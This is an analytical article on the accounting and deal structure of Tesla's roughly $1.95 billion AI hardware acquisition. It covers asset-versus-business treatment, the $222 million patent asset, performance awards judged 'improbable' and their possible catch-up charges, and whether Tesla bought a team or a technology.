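A company that buys a business records each thing it bought at fair value, roughly the price it would fetch in an ordinary sale. If it paid more than the total, it records the excess as goodwill, an asset that covers whatever it could not list separately, such as the skills of the staff. A company that buys a group of assets rather than a business cannot record goodwill, and instead divides what it spent among the assets in proportion to their fair values.

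Deloitte's *C.1 Overview and Scope* compares the two methods. These differences matter most for a technology start-up:

| Item | Buying a business | Buying assets |
|---|---|---|
| Price above fair value | Goodwill | Spread over the assets |
| Direct costs of the deal, such as lawyers' fees | Expense at once | Part of the assets' cost |
| Part of the price that depends on a later event | Fair value at closing | Usually nothing until payment is probable and the buyer can estimate it, or until the outcome is known |
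| Unfinished research | Asset | Expense at once, unless it has another future use |
| Existing team of employees | No separate asset | Usually a separate asset |
| Time to correct the first figures | Up to one year | None set in the rules |

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the US rules, had a project to narrow these differences but dropped it in June 2022.

An "asset acquisition" can be the purchase of a whole company, so Tesla could have bought all of the target's shares rather than just a patent. FASB (2017), an update to the accounting rules, gives the example of a drug company that buys all of a legal entity holding one unfinished drug. The buyer owns the entity, but for accounting purposes it has bought an asset.

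### The screen test

A buyer first applies a quick test, often called the screen test, which can show that a purchase is not a business. It has four steps:

1. The buyer lists what it acquired at fair value, leaving out cash and deferred tax assets (future tax savings).
2. It adds any amount it paid above the fair value of the identifiable assets, after subtracting liabilities.
3. It combines assets that count as one, and groups those that are similar.
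4. It compares the largest asset or group with the total. If that asset or group makes up "substantially all" of the value, the purchase is not a business and the test ends.

FASB does not define "substantially all". Accountants generally take it to mean 90%, according to the advisory firm Stout.

Suppose a buyer pays $205 million for a chip start-up that has no debts. The start-up owns a patent worth $190 million, test equipment worth $6 million and $5 million of cash, so the buyer has paid $4 million more than these assets are worth. The test leaves out the cash but counts the extra $4 million, so the total is $200 million. The patent is 95% of that, so the purchase does not count as a business, even if the start-up's engineers join the buyer.

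If the buyer had paid $245 million for the same company, the excess would be $44 million and the total $240 million. The patent would make up only 79% of the total, so the buyer would have to go on to the second test.

The result can also depend on which assets the buyer may combine. A buyer cannot combine a patent with test equipment, because one is intangible and the other is physical. It also cannot combine two projects with very different risks. In another of FASB's examples, a buyer acquires two unfinished drugs of equal value, one for diabetes and one for Alzheimer's disease. The drugs have different patients and risks, so the buyer cannot combine them, and neither alone makes up nearly all of the value. A chip for cars and a chip for training AI models in data centres might count as two different assets for similar reasons.

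Closely related intellectual property can count as one asset. FASB treats a yogurt brand's trademark, trade name and recipes that way. Tesla may have done the same with its purchase, since it described "a patent and related developed technology intangible asset", in the singular.

### The second test

If no single asset or group dominates, the buyer looks for an input, such as a patent or a half-finished design, and a "substantive process", which is an important way of turning that input into a product or service. Together, the two must contribute significantly to producing something of value.

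When a start-up has no revenue, the purchase includes a process only if it includes an organised workforce that has the skills to develop the input and whose contribution is critical. Payroll and billing staff would not be enough.

The two drug projects in FASB's example fail this test because no employees come with them. In another example, a buyer takes over an idle factory and its furloughed workers. The workers know how to run the machines, but the buyer gets no product designs or other input for them to work on, so this is not a business either. A biotech company with several different drug projects and the scientists to develop them qualifies as a business, although it has never sold anything. A chip start-up with a design team and several unfinished chips would look much like the biotech company.

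A company that already has revenue can qualify as a business in more ways. It can have an organised workforce, a contract that gives access to one, or a production process that is scarce or hard to replace. The yogurt brand qualifies because its manufacturing process is unique to it, even though no employees move to the buyer.

FASB requires a company to consider whether a typical buyer in the market could run the purchase as a business, regardless of the company's own plans for it. Tesla therefore could not treat the target as a set of assets merely because it planned to merge the team into its own chip group.

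### How Tesla could have reached "asset acquisition"

Tesla called the purchase an asset acquisition, but the passage that Electrek quoted does not say which test led to that result.

If Tesla relied on the screen test, the patent and related technology must have made up nearly all of the value. If their fair value was $222 million and the threshold was 90%, everything else could be worth no more than about $25 million. A good chip team might seem worth far more than that, and in the biotech example the buyer counts the value of the scientists' knowledge.

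But the result depends on how the buyer pays for the team. Awards that count as pay for future work are not part of the price, so Tesla would leave them out of the calculation. If the full $1.73 billion counted as part of the price, the patent would make up only 11% of the total and Tesla would have had to apply the second test. A buyer that pays for a team mainly through awards for future work can therefore pass the screen test even if the patent accounts for a small fraction of what the buyer may eventually spend.

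If Tesla relied on the second test and the target had no revenue, the purchase must have lacked either an organised workforce that could develop the technology or anything for such a workforce to develop. Tesla attached service conditions to the deal, which suggests that at least some of the target's people came to work for it, but they may have been too few, or had the wrong mix of skills, to count as an organised workforce.

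### What the $222 million includes

When a company buys assets, the amount it records for a patent can differ from the patent's market value. Suppose a company pays $240 million for a patent worth $180 million and test equipment worth $20 million. The table shows what it would record under each method, in millions of dollars.

| | Fair value | If it is a business | If it is only assets |
|---|---|---|---|
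| Patent | 180 | 180 | 216 |
| Test equipment | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Goodwill | – | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 240 | 240 |

Under the asset method, the extra $40 million must be added to the recorded values of the assets, so the patent appears at $216 million, 20% above its fair value. Deloitte's *C.3 Allocating the Cost in an Asset Acquisition* advises a buyer in this position first to check whether it missed an asset, made a mistake in its valuations or actually bought a business. If the buyer paid less than the assets were worth, it would normally record them below their fair values.

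If Tesla used the screen test, the gap should be smaller, because little of the value can lie outside the main asset. The $222 million may then be close to an appraisal of the patent and related technology, though not of the whole deal.

The figure may also include some of Tesla's direct costs, such as legal fees for the purchase, though these would probably be small. The date Tesla chose for valuing its shares could matter more. A company buying a business must value its own shares on the day it takes control, but Deloitte notes that the rules on buying assets do not specify a date. If Tesla's share price had been 5% lower on the date it used, Tesla would have recorded an asset of about $211 million for the same shares.

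Tax can also raise the recorded amount. If a company buys a start-up's shares, it may be unable to deduct what it paid for the patent from its taxable income. In that case, it records a liability for the extra tax and adds the same amount to the patent's recorded value. If the company could deduct nothing and paid tax at the 21% US federal rate, it would record a $175 million payment as an asset of about $222 million ($175 million divided by 0.79) and a liability of about $47 million.

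An increase of that size is hard to reconcile with Tesla's totals. Allowing for rounding, the unconditional part was between $210 million and $230 million, so the asset is at most about $12 million larger than the payment.

After closing, Tesla must normally spread the cost of the patent over its useful life (amortisation). A US patent generally lasts 20 years from the application, but a chip design can become obsolete much sooner. The passage Electrek quoted does not give a useful life, but the expense would be $44.4 million a year over five years or $22.2 million a year over ten. If the patent lost much of its value early, Tesla might have to record the loss sooner.

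The patent could keep its value even if Tesla never used the technology. Accountants use the term "defensive asset" for a patent held mainly to stop competitors from using an idea. Deloitte says the buyer should still record such a patent and value it by the best use other companies could make of it. Tesla could therefore record $222 million for the technology while also calling the performance conditions "improbable".

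### Unfinished research and the team

Tesla's description of the technology as "developed" matters because a company that buys assets must account for finished and unfinished technology differently. If $100 million of the $222 million had been for an unfinished chip with no other use, Tesla would have had to record that amount as an expense immediately. If Tesla had bought a business instead of assets, it would have kept the unfinished chip on its balance sheet until it completed or abandoned the project.

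Unfinished research can stay on the balance sheet after an asset purchase if the buyer has another future use for it, such as a circuit design meant for one chip that might also work in others. Tesla's wording suggests that it considered the technology finished, at least for accounting purposes. Such technology may still not be ready to use in a car or a data centre. A start-up could have a tested and patented way of connecting chips while a complete processor that uses it is still years away.

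A company that buys a business includes the value of the team in goodwill. It cannot record the team as a separate asset, because it cannot sell the team and does not own it under a contract. A purchase of assets alone creates no goodwill, so FASB set a less strict test for recording intangible assets in those purchases, and the buyer generally records the team separately.

The passage that Electrek quoted mentions no such asset, and the totals suggest that any would be small. If the unconditional part was at most $230 million and the patent accounted for $222 million, only about $8 million remained for the team, any equipment and any unfinished research combined. That amount could be larger if Tesla also took on the target's debts, since a buyer that assumes debts gets more assets for the same payment. Tesla's third-quarter balance sheet has no separate line for intangible assets, so it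 doesn't show whether Tesla recorded such an asset.

Even if Tesla did record an asset for the team, the amount might be a poor measure of the engineers' ability. Appraisers often value a workforce by estimating what it would cost to recruit and train a replacement. For 100 engineers at $80,000 each, that would be $8 million. If the same engineers held all $1.73 billion in awards, they could earn an average of $17.3 million each over years of successful work.

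### Where the price ends and pay begins

A buyer must separate what it pays for the company from what it pays people for their later work. If a seller automatically loses a payment when she stops working for the buyer, US accounting rules for buying a business treat that payment as compensation for her later work, whatever the contract calls it. Companies generally make the same distinction when they buy assets rather than a whole business.

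Suppose Tesla promises $100 million of shares to one person. The treatment depends on who that person is and what she must do to receive them:

| Recipient and condition | Price or pay? | Recorded as an asset at closing |
|---|---|---|
| Outside investor, no condition | Price | $100 million |
| Outside investor, if the chip ships | Price | Usually nothing |
| Founder, if she stays for three years | Pay | Nothing |
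| Founder, if she stays and the chip ships | Pay | Nothing |
| Founder, if the chip ships, even if she has left | Depends on the other terms | Usually nothing |

In the last case, accountants look for other signs that the money is pay. If founders who join the buyer receive more per share than investors who do not, the extra amount is probably pay. If a founder's salary is far below what similar employees earn, the later payment may be making up the difference. The payment looks more like part of the price if all former shareholders receive the same amount per share and the founder's salary is normal.

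Under the rule, money for shares a founder already owned can count as pay. In the earlier re-vesting example, the $10 million the founder received at closing counts as price, and the $50 million she had to earn by staying counts as pay. If she had received the full $60 million at closing, all of it would have counted as price, even though the company and its technology would be the same.

The $222 million in Tesla's deal is part of the purchase price. The performance-based awards count as pay, because Tesla discussed them under "stock-based compensation expense". Any awards that depend only on continued service should also count as pay.

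But Tesla has not said that the whole $1.73 billion is pay. Any earnout for outside investors would be part of the price, though Tesla would usually leave it out of the asset at closing because payment was not yet probable. The accounts would show the difference only if the milestone became probable. If investors were due $300 million, Tesla would normally add it to the cost of the technology, raising the original $222 million to $522 million before amortisation. If the $300 million were for employee awards, Tesla would record it as a pay expense instead.

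### Whether Tesla put only $222 million of "hard value" on the company

Electrek wrote that Tesla "assigned just $222 million of hard value to what it bought", and later called this "real, recognized value". "Recognized" is accurate, since this is the only asset Tesla is known to have recorded for the deal. The figure is also close to what Tesla was willing to pay without conditions, so it shows roughly how much Tesla could lose if the team left and the technology failed.

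The accounting does not support the implication of "hard value" that Tesla appraised everything it bought at $222 million. Tesla could not add pay for future work to the asset, however valuable it expected the work to be. It would also have left out a later payment to investors until that payment became probable.

How a contract divides the money can change the value of the recorded asset, even if the technology is the same. Suppose two buyers each agree to pay up to $500 million for identical start-ups whose only asset is a patent. The first pays everything at closing and records a $500 million asset. The second pays $200 million at closing and promises the founders $300 million if they stay for three years. It records a $200 million asset, though it may eventually pay the same total.

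The full $1.95 billion overstates the asset in Tesla's accounts, although Tesla wrote that it had acquired the company "for $1.95 billion in Tesla common stock and equity awards". Even if employees earn all their awards, Tesla will record the cost as an expense rather than add it to the patent's value on its balance sheet.

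## What "improbable" means and when the cost would appear

Tesla recorded no expense in the second quarter for the hardware deal's performance-based awards because it judged their conditions "improbable". US accounting rules can allow this even when a company thinks the technology is more likely to succeed than fail. If Tesla changes its judgement later, it will have to record the expense for earlier quarters all at once. That charge could exceed a quarter's operating profit.

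### The accounting rule

Tesla treats the awards as pay, so it must follow ASC 718, the US accounting rules on share-based pay. A company values an award on the day it grants it. A plain share award is worth roughly the number of shares times the share price. The company does not reduce this value for the chance that a performance condition fails, and it normally keeps the same value whatever the share price does later. If Tesla granted an engineer 275,000 shares at $364, it would record a total expense of about $100 million, even if the shares were worth $200 million when they vested.

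Elon Musk's 2018 options show how much the two amounts can differ. He exercised them in June at a gain of about $116 billion. Tesla had written in April that it would record no further expense for them because it had already recorded their full grant-date value.

A company records no expense until it is "probable" that the performance condition will be met. US accounting rules define "probable" as likely to occur but give no percentage. Accounting firms commonly look for a chance of about 70% to 80%, so a milestone with a 60% chance would usually fall short. Under international accounting rules, "probable" usually means more likely than not, so the same milestone would pass.

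The expense also doesn't rise gradually with the odds. The table shows a $1 billion award under a 75% threshold.

| Tesla's estimate of success | Average payout at those odds | Expense |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 million | None |
| 60% | $600 million | None |
| 80% | $800 million | Starts, based on the full $1 billion |

Accountants generally don't treat some conditions as probable until they happen. A stock market listing is one example, so a start-up that plans to list next Tuesday still records no expense today for awards that vest on listing.

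### Whether Tesla conceded that the bet may fail

Electrek wrote that Tesla was "all but conceding it may not pan out", and called the judgement an unusual disclosure about a company Tesla had just bought for up to $2 billion.

The first claim is literally correct but weak, since any new chip may fail. Tesla's judgement implies that it put the chance of success below about 70% to 80%. It would have recorded no expense whether its estimate was 65% or 5%. Electrek correctly explained that Tesla records an expense only as the milestones become likely, but then read "improbable" in its everyday sense of unlikely.

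Tesla's use of "improbable" gives that reading some support, because in April it described most of Musk's milestones as "not probable of achievement", which sounds milder. But accountants use the two terms interchangeably. ASC 718 has a category of award changes called "improbable-to-probable", where "improbable" means anything less than probable. Tesla's lawyers or accountants could easily have taken the word from there.

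Tesla closed the deal during the second quarter, so it made this judgement no more than three months after taking over the company. At that stage, few new chips would look 75% certain to reach a product, even among those that eventually do.

### Tesla's other performance awards

Tesla's April filing shows that it often makes this judgement about its own staff's awards. At the end of March, Tesla had $1.84 billion of expense still to record for performance-based awards to employees other than Musk. Of that, $721 million was for awards whose conditions it considered probable, and about $1.12 billion, or 61%, was for awards whose conditions it did not. The 61% overstates the share of awards that Tesla doubted, because Tesla had already recorded part of the expense for the probable ones. Even so, the hardware team's awards look fairly ordinary by comparison.

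Musk's 2025 pay award, about 424 million shares in 12 equal parts, is a larger precedent. To earn each part, Musk must stay in an eligible job while Tesla reaches a target stock market value and one of 12 operational milestones, such as a number of robots delivered or a level of profit. Tesla starts recording the expense for a part when it considers an operational milestone probable, regardless of progress towards the market value. Tesla calls this judgement "subjective" and lists the product roadmap, regulation, competition and its own financial projections among the inputs.

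At the end of March, Tesla considered only one of the 12 milestones probable, the delivery of 20 million vehicles. It still had $9.97 billion of expense to record over 9.4 years for the part tied to that milestone, or about $265 million a quarter. It recorded $260 million in the first quarter. Tesla had not begun to record the possible expense for the other 11 parts, which was between $105.8 billion and $120.4 billion.

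The milestone that passed is one Tesla could reach at its current pace of deliveries. By October it had delivered more than 10 million cars in total, including 486,532 in the third quarter, according to the Tencent News article *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). If all of those count toward the target, Tesla would need just over five more years at that quarterly pace, and Musk has until September 2035.

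One of the milestones that did not pass was 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. Tesla had 1.74 million by the end of September, 67% more than a year earlier, 苏 reported. At that growth rate it would reach 10 million in about three and a half years. Growth usually slows, so Tesla had reason for caution in March, but few readers would take its judgement as an admission that the software business will probably fail. There is even less past data for predicting the deployment of a newly bought chip technology.

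Awards that Tesla considers improbable sometimes never result in an expense. Tesla recorded none for Musk's interim award, which he forfeited because of a court decision rather than a technical failure.

### When a milestone becomes probable

Suppose Tesla grants the hardware team $1 billion of awards that all vest after four years if the holders still work at Tesla and the technology is in use. For the first five quarters, Tesla considers the milestone improbable. At the end of the sixth quarter, 18 months after the grant, a working chip comes back from the factory, and Tesla decides that deployment within the four years is probable.

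By then, the team has worked 18 of the required 48 months, so Tesla must immediately record 18/48 of the award, or $375 million, as a catch-up charge. It spreads the remaining $625 million over the last ten quarters, at $62.5 million each.

| Quarter | Tesla's judgement | Expense in the quarter | Total recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Improbable | None | None |
| 6 | Probable | $375 million | $375 million |
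| 7 to 16 | Probable | $62.5 million each | $1 billion by quarter 16 |

If Tesla had considered the milestone probable from the start, it would have recorded $62.5 million in each of the 16 quarters. The total is the same, but waiting puts six quarters' worth of expense into one quarter.

A different vesting schedule could make the catch-up charge much larger. If the holders earned a quarter of the award for each year they worked, and received what they had earned once the chip was in use, Tesla would have to account for each quarter of the award separately. After 18 months the holders would have completed all the work for the first $250 million, three-quarters of the work for the second, half for the third and three-eighths for the fourth, so the catch-up charge would be about $656 million. In the most extreme case, the milestone would become probable only after the holders had finished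 all their required service, and Tesla would record the full $1 billion in one fiscal quarter.

If the milestone then fails, Tesla has to reverse the expense it has recorded. For example, if Tesla canceled the project after three years, when it had recorded $750 million, and the awards lapsed, the reversal would raise that quarter's operating profit by $750 million. Tesla might also have to write down the $222 million patent, which would offset part of the gain.

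If an engineer resigned before her award vested, Tesla would make a smaller reversal, covering only the expense for her award. Tesla applies the same rule to Musk and would reverse the expense for any shares he forfeits by leaving.

If Tesla reached an operational milestone and Musk completed his service, but the share price never got high enough to meet the market-value target, he would lose the shares but Tesla would keep the expense in its accounts. Tesla has mentioned no share-price target in the hardware deal, so a missed milestone there should lead to a full reversal of the expense.

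Tesla could also save an award that was unlikely to vest by making its milestone easier. If the change made the milestone probable instead of improbable, Tesla would have to revalue the award on the day of the change. If the engineer's 275,000 shares had risen from $364 to $546 each by then, the expense would be $150 million instead of $100 million. This gives Tesla a reason to choose achievable milestones at the start, or to relax them before its share price rises.

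### The size of the charge next to Tesla's profit

Tesla's operating income fell 57% to $398 million in the second quarter, according to an investment firm note, *Tesla Inc. (TSLA:NASDAQ) Q2 2026 results* (Vermeulen, 2026). A $375 million catch-up charge would have left $23 million. If the same schedule applied to the whole $1.73 billion conditional part, the catch-up charge would be about $649 million, followed by $108 million a quarter. Tesla would then have reported a second-quarter operating loss of about $251 million.

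The second quarter was unusually weak, so the charge looks largest when compared with it. The table compares both charges with the other quarters of 2026, using Tesla's figure for the first quarter and 苏's for the third.

| Quarter of 2026 | Operating income | $375 million charge | $649 million charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $941 million | 40% | 69% |
| Second | $398 million | 94% | 163% |
| Third | $718 million | 52% | 90% |

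Tesla's judgement affected its second-quarter profit much less than these percentages might suggest. If Tesla had closed the deal on 1 April and considered every milestone probable that day, it would have recorded one quarter's normal expense, or $108 million on a four-year schedule. That is 27% of operating income, which would have mattered in a poor quarter. The expense would be smaller with a later closing date and larger with a shorter service period.

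### Awards that require only service

An award that depends only on continued service has no milestone to assess, so Tesla would begin recording the expense as soon as the required service began. A $500 million award of this kind over four years would add $31.25 million in expense each quarter from the start, even if everyone involved expected the technology to fail.

The July passage that Electrek quoted mentions no expense for such awards. If the deal includes any, their expense should be part of Tesla's total stock-based compensation.

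Tesla's stock-based compensation totals don't show whether the second quarter included an expense for the hardware team. Tesla recorded $1.03 billion in the first quarter and $2.18 billion in the first half, which leaves about $1.15 billion for the second quarter, or $120 million more than in the first. That increase could easily include $31 million for the hardware team, but it could also come from ordinary awards to other employees or a change in the expense for Musk's award.

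If $500 million of the conditional part required only service, Tesla's "improbable" judgement would apply to $1.23 billion rather than the full $1.73 billion.

### The third quarter and the lines to watch

Tesla probably did not change its judgement about the milestones in the third quarter. According to Lambert, it recorded $1.17 billion of stock-based compensation, about $20 million more than in the second quarter. By 30 September the hardware team had worked for Tesla for three to six months. If Tesla had decided by then that all the milestones were probable, the catch-up charge on $1.73 billion spread over four years would have been $108 million to $216 million, well above the actual increase.

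This evidence is indirect. A fall in the expense for other awards could have hidden the charge, and Tesla could have changed its assessment of one small milestone without much effect on the total. The note on equity awards in the October filing is better evidence, because a single word there can show a change that isn't visible in the total.

The "Other Performance-Based Grants" paragraph in that note covers performance awards to employees other than Musk, so the hardware team's awards most likely belong there. The unrecorded expense was $1.84 billion in March, and adding $1.73 billion would nearly double it. That increase alone would show only that Tesla had granted the awards. A jump in the smaller figure for awards "probable of achievement", which was $721 million in March, would suggest that Tesla had changed its judgement.

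The charge would probably appear under research and development, where Tesla already records most of the expense for these grants. The same note divides stock-based compensation by department, and research and development accounted for $421 million in the first quarter. The charge would be easier to see there than in total research spending, which rose 69% from a year earlier to $2.76 billion in the third quarter, according to 苏. A catch-up charge of $375 million would stand out even in that total, but $62.5 million a quarter would be only about 2% of it.

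Tesla's annual report for 2026, due early next year, will contain the first audited financial statements since the deal. The auditor will have to check the evidence behind Tesla's judgement, such as its product plans and test results. If Tesla has decided to put the target's technology into a particular product by a particular date, it would be hard to justify calling the milestone "improbable", unless the milestone requires much wider use.

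### Why adjusted profit would not show it

Tesla also publishes an adjusted profit, which leaves out stock-based compensation. In the first quarter, it reported net income of $0.5 billion under standard accounting rules and $1.5 billion on its adjusted measure, which also excluded gains and losses on digital assets such as bitcoin. A catch-up charge of $375 million would reduce net income under standard rules but not adjusted profit.

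Standard and adjusted earnings per share can differ widely. In the third quarter, Tesla earned 22 cents a share under standard accounting rules and 48 cents after adjustments. A $375 million charge would be about 11 cents a share before tax, or half the standard figure, but an investor who followed only the adjusted figure would not see it.

The gap between the two measures is still a poor way to detect the charge, because other items can cancel it out. In the second quarter, the standard figure was 32 cents and Vermeulen put the adjusted figure at 33 cents, although Tesla had excluded more than $1 billion of stock-based compensation. Net income was $1.11 billion, far above operating income, so Tesla must have had large gains outside its operations and excluded most of those too. A reconciliation in Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) lists the adjustments separately.

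The charge would not reduce cash flow either, since Tesla pays it in shares. When Tesla calculates its operating cash flow, it adds stock-based compensation back to net income. In the third quarter it added back $1.17 billion, more than its net income of $0.80 billion, according to Lambert.

Musk's pay award uses a similar measure. Eight of its 12 operational milestones require Tesla to reach a set level of "Adjusted EBITDA", its profit before stock-based compensation, interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. Paying the hardware team $1.73 billion in cash salaries would lower that figure, but paying the same amount in share awards does not.

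## Whether Tesla bought a team, a product or both

Tesla probably bought both a team and a technology that the team still has to get into use. The press has leaned towards seeing the deal as an acqui-hire, the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. In July, Electrek wrote that the deal had "the hallmarks of an acqui-hire, not a conventional acquisition". Tesla's published terms support this reading less than they first seem to, because at least part of the payment depends on the technology.

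### Four ways to get engineers or their technology

| Method | What the buyer mainly wants | Who gets the money | What usually happens to the start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recruitment | Particular people | The people it hires | It carries on without them |
| Acqui-hire | The team | Investors and staff | It closes, and often its product does too |
| Product purchase | The technology, product or customers | All the owners | It becomes part of the buyer |
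| Licence with hiring | The right to use the technology, and the leading engineers | The start-up, its owners and the people who move | It survives as a separate company, usually a smaller one |

Tesla has bought a product before. In 2019 it paid a little over $200 million in shares for Maxwell Technologies, largely to get its solvent-free method of making battery electrodes. Two years later Tesla sold Maxwell's older business, which made energy-storage devices called ultracapacitors.

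One way to tell these deals apart is by what would ruin them. If every engineer resigned the day after closing, an acqui-hire would be nearly worthless, but the buyer of a finished product would still have something to sell. If the technology did not work, the product buyer would have wasted its money, while the acqui-hirer would give the engineers another project.

### Why a buyer pays for the whole company

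Courts in California generally refuse to enforce contracts that stop people from joining a competitor. A large company there can therefore hire a start-up's engineers one by one without paying the start-up's investors. The law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky asked in *Acqui-hiring* (2013) why companies such as Google and Facebook so often bought the start-up instead.

Their main answer is that engineers want to stay on good terms with investors. An engineer who walks out and leaves the investors with an empty company may struggle to raise money for her next one. If the company is bought instead, she can say she sold it, which sounds better than saying it failed. A sale may also reduce engineers' taxes if part of their money counts as proceeds from shares instead of wages.

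Suppose a start-up with ten engineers has spent most of the $20 million its investors put in, and its app has few users. A large company thinks the team is worth $50 million. If the engineers resigned and joined the large company directly, they could share the whole $50 million. In an acqui-hire, the investors might get $15 million for their shares and the engineers $35 million, so each engineer would give up an average of $1.5 million to keep the investors' goodwill.

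Coyle and Polsky describe buyers dividing the money into two pools. One pays for the start-up's shares, and the other pays the engineers who move, usually in awards that vest over several years. The buyer cares mostly about the total, so the investors and the engineers are in effect bargaining with each other over the split.

Tesla's numbers resemble these two pools. The unconditional $222 million could be for the shares and the conditional $1.73 billion for the engineers. But the typical start-up in Coyle and Polsky's account was small and struggling, and its investors were glad to recover part of their investment. An unconditional $222 million is a lot to pay for a company whose product nobody wants.

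The argument from California law may not apply to Tesla's target either, since the target's location is unknown. Tesla is headquartered in Austin, and Texas courts can enforce non-compete agreements if the terms are reasonable. If the target's engineers worked in Texas under such agreements, Tesla may have needed the company's consent to employ them, and buying the company would have been the simplest way to get it.

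Chip engineers are also harder to separate from their employer's property than the software engineers Coyle and Polsky mostly had in mind. A programmer can often rebuild an app in a few months, but a chip design includes years of circuit layouts and test results that belong to the start-up, and an engineer who took them to Tesla would risk a lawsuit. Even a buyer that wanted only the engineers might pay for the patents so that they could keep using what they knew.

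### The argument that Tesla mainly bought people

Electrek's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. About 89% of the price is conditional.
2. Conditions of service pay people for continued work.
3. Tesla recorded only $222 million as an asset.
4. So Tesla mainly bought people.

Tesla needed chip engineers. In August 2025 it disbanded the team behind Dojo, the supercomputer it had designed to train its driving software. About 20 of its members had recently left for DensityAI, and Peter Bannon, who led Dojo, was leaving too, according to Verdict. Tesla finished designing its AI5 chip in April, nearly two years behind Musk's original schedule. Electrek's *Tesla loses another top chip engineer to ex-Dojo startup DensityAI* put volume production no earlier than mid-2027.

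In April, before the deal closed, Electrek read the same conditions more cautiously, as a sign that the target had "promising but unproven technology" and that the deal was partly a way to keep the engineers. Gizmodo's *Tesla Reveals Mysterious $2 Billion AI Hardware Deal in SEC Filing* inferred from Electrek's reading that Tesla might be buying "a team as much as a product". Basenor's *Tesla's $2B AI Hardware Acquisition*, a blog post by a seller of Tesla accessories, called the structure a "retention and deployment incentive".

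Tesla described the conditions the same way in April and July. The main new information in July was the accounting, so Electrek's move from "partly" to "acqui-hire" relies heavily on the $222 million figure, which isn't enough to support it.

### Where the argument is weak

Most of the price is conditional, which shows that Tesla was unsure about the people, the technology or both, but doesn't show what the money is for. Drug companies routinely promise most of the price of an unproven drug only if it passes its trials, and they may not want any of the seller's employees. A buyer of an unproven chip could do the same.

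The premise about service is also true, but the share of the money it applies to is unknown. The service-only awards would have to exceed $975 million, or 56% of the conditional part, for more than half of the maximum price to depend only on people staying. Nothing Tesla has published confirms that or rules it out, and the only awards Tesla is known to have discussed separately are the performance-based ones.

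The small size of the asset, only 11% of the price, adds little to the argument because it mostly follows from the fact that 89% of the price is conditional. The accounting rules kept the conditional part out of the asset, so the asset had to be close to the unconditional part of the price.

The milestones are the best evidence against a pure acqui-hire, in which the buyer usually closes the product and moves the engineers to its own projects. If Tesla planned to drop the technology, it would have no reason to make the engineers' pay depend on "the successful deployment of the company's technology". It would do better to pay them for staying or for finishing its own AI6 chip.

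Tesla's description of the milestones as "improbable" is weak support for the acqui-hire reading. It may mean that Tesla never cared much about them, but awards that look hopeless are a poor way to keep people, and a buyer that mainly wanted the engineers to stay would have offered awards that vested with time.

The patent in Tesla's accounts is limited evidence that Tesla bought a product, because it does not prove that Tesla wanted the patent. An asset acquisition has no goodwill, so even if Tesla paid $222 million mainly to satisfy the target's investors, some of that money could have been recorded under "a patent and related developed technology".

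### A team paid to finish a particular technology

The terms make most sense if the team and the technology are worth far more together than apart. In a hypothetical case, a half-finished chip design might be worth $200 million to Tesla without its designers, because Tesla's own engineers would need years to understand it. The designers might be worth $300 million without the design, as additions to Tesla's existing chip group. If together they could produce a chip that saves Tesla $2 billion, $1.5 billion of that value would exist only if the same people finished the same design, so it couldn't sensibly be assigned to either the team or the technology.

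A careful buyer would pay a modest amount upfront and make most of the price conditional on the people staying and the chip working. Tesla's terms, as far as they are public, fit that description. They are also consistent with Tesla's use of the word "developed" for technology it had yet to deploy.

The mixed reading also has a weakness, because it fits almost any split of the payments. Tesla would have bought mostly people if the service-only awards turned out to be $1.5 billion, but mostly a technology if they were $50 million and outside investors held most of the milestone payments. The mixed reading is the best guess only because Tesla named both kinds of condition and gave no amounts.

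Tesla's actions if the project goes badly would be better evidence of what it wanted than anything in its filings so far. If it cancelled the technology and gave the engineers new awards to work on AI6, that would show it valued them without their product. If it let the awards lapse and the engineers leave, it probably wanted the chip. If it lost most of the team but deployed the technology anyway, it would have got a product, whatever it had intended to buy.

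### Whether acquired employees stay

Buying a company is, on average, a poor way to keep its staff. J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher at the Wharton School, compared workers who joined a company when it bought their high-tech start-up with similar workers it hired normally. His paper *Predictable Exodus* (2018), which used US Census records linking workers to their employers, found that 33% of the acquired workers left in the first year, compared with 12% of the ordinary hires.

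Kim's explanation is that most acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, don't choose their new employer. The founders and investors agree to the sale, so an engineer who joined a start-up because she disliked large companies can end up working for one. Consistent with this, Kim found that workers who seemed to prefer start-ups were the most likely to leave. Those who left were also more likely to start their own companies, some of which competed with the buyer.

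If a third of the team left in the first year, before any awards had begun to vest, about $570 million of the $1.73 billion would lapse, assuming the awards were spread evenly. Existing shareholders would avoid that much dilution, but Tesla would have to finish the chip with two-thirds of the people who understood it.

The figure for Tesla could well be lower. Kim's sample covers all kinds of staff at many start-ups, and probably few of them held awards near this size. Buyers also dismiss some people after a purchase, and the Census records don't distinguish dismissals from resignations. Tesla's service conditions are meant to prevent the departures Kim measured, so his numbers are a better guide to why Tesla would want those conditions than to how well they will work.

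The average also doesn't show who leaves. Losing the one architect who knows why the memory controller works as it does may hurt the project more than losing five verification engineers, who can usually be replaced within a few months. A buyer that understood this would concentrate its awards on a few people. Tesla hasn't disclosed how many people hold the awards, so outsiders can't tell whether it did.

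Large awards can delay departures without preventing them. If most of an award vests on one day, the holder has a strong reason to stay until then and much less reason afterwards. A milestone award vests at deployment, so Tesla's best chip designers could leave just after the first version ships, when Tesla would need them for the second.

### Three deals with better-known terms

Other AI companies bought teams and technology together in 2025, and the press learned much more about their terms.

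In December 2025, Nvidia agreed a deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models. Groq described it as a non-exclusive licence for its technology. Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, its president Sunny Madra and other staff moved to Nvidia, while Groq continued under a new chief executive. CNBC reported a price of about $20 billion in cash, nearly three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq in September. Axios reported that about 90% of Groq's staff would move to Nvidia, and that they would receive cash for their vested shares and Nvidia stock, vesting over time, in place of their unvested ones.

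Three months earlier, Nvidia had made a smaller deal of the same type with Enfabrica, which designs chips that connect AI processors. CNBC reported that Nvidia paid more than $900 million in cash and stock to license Enfabrica's technology and hire its chief executive, Rochan Sankar, and other employees.

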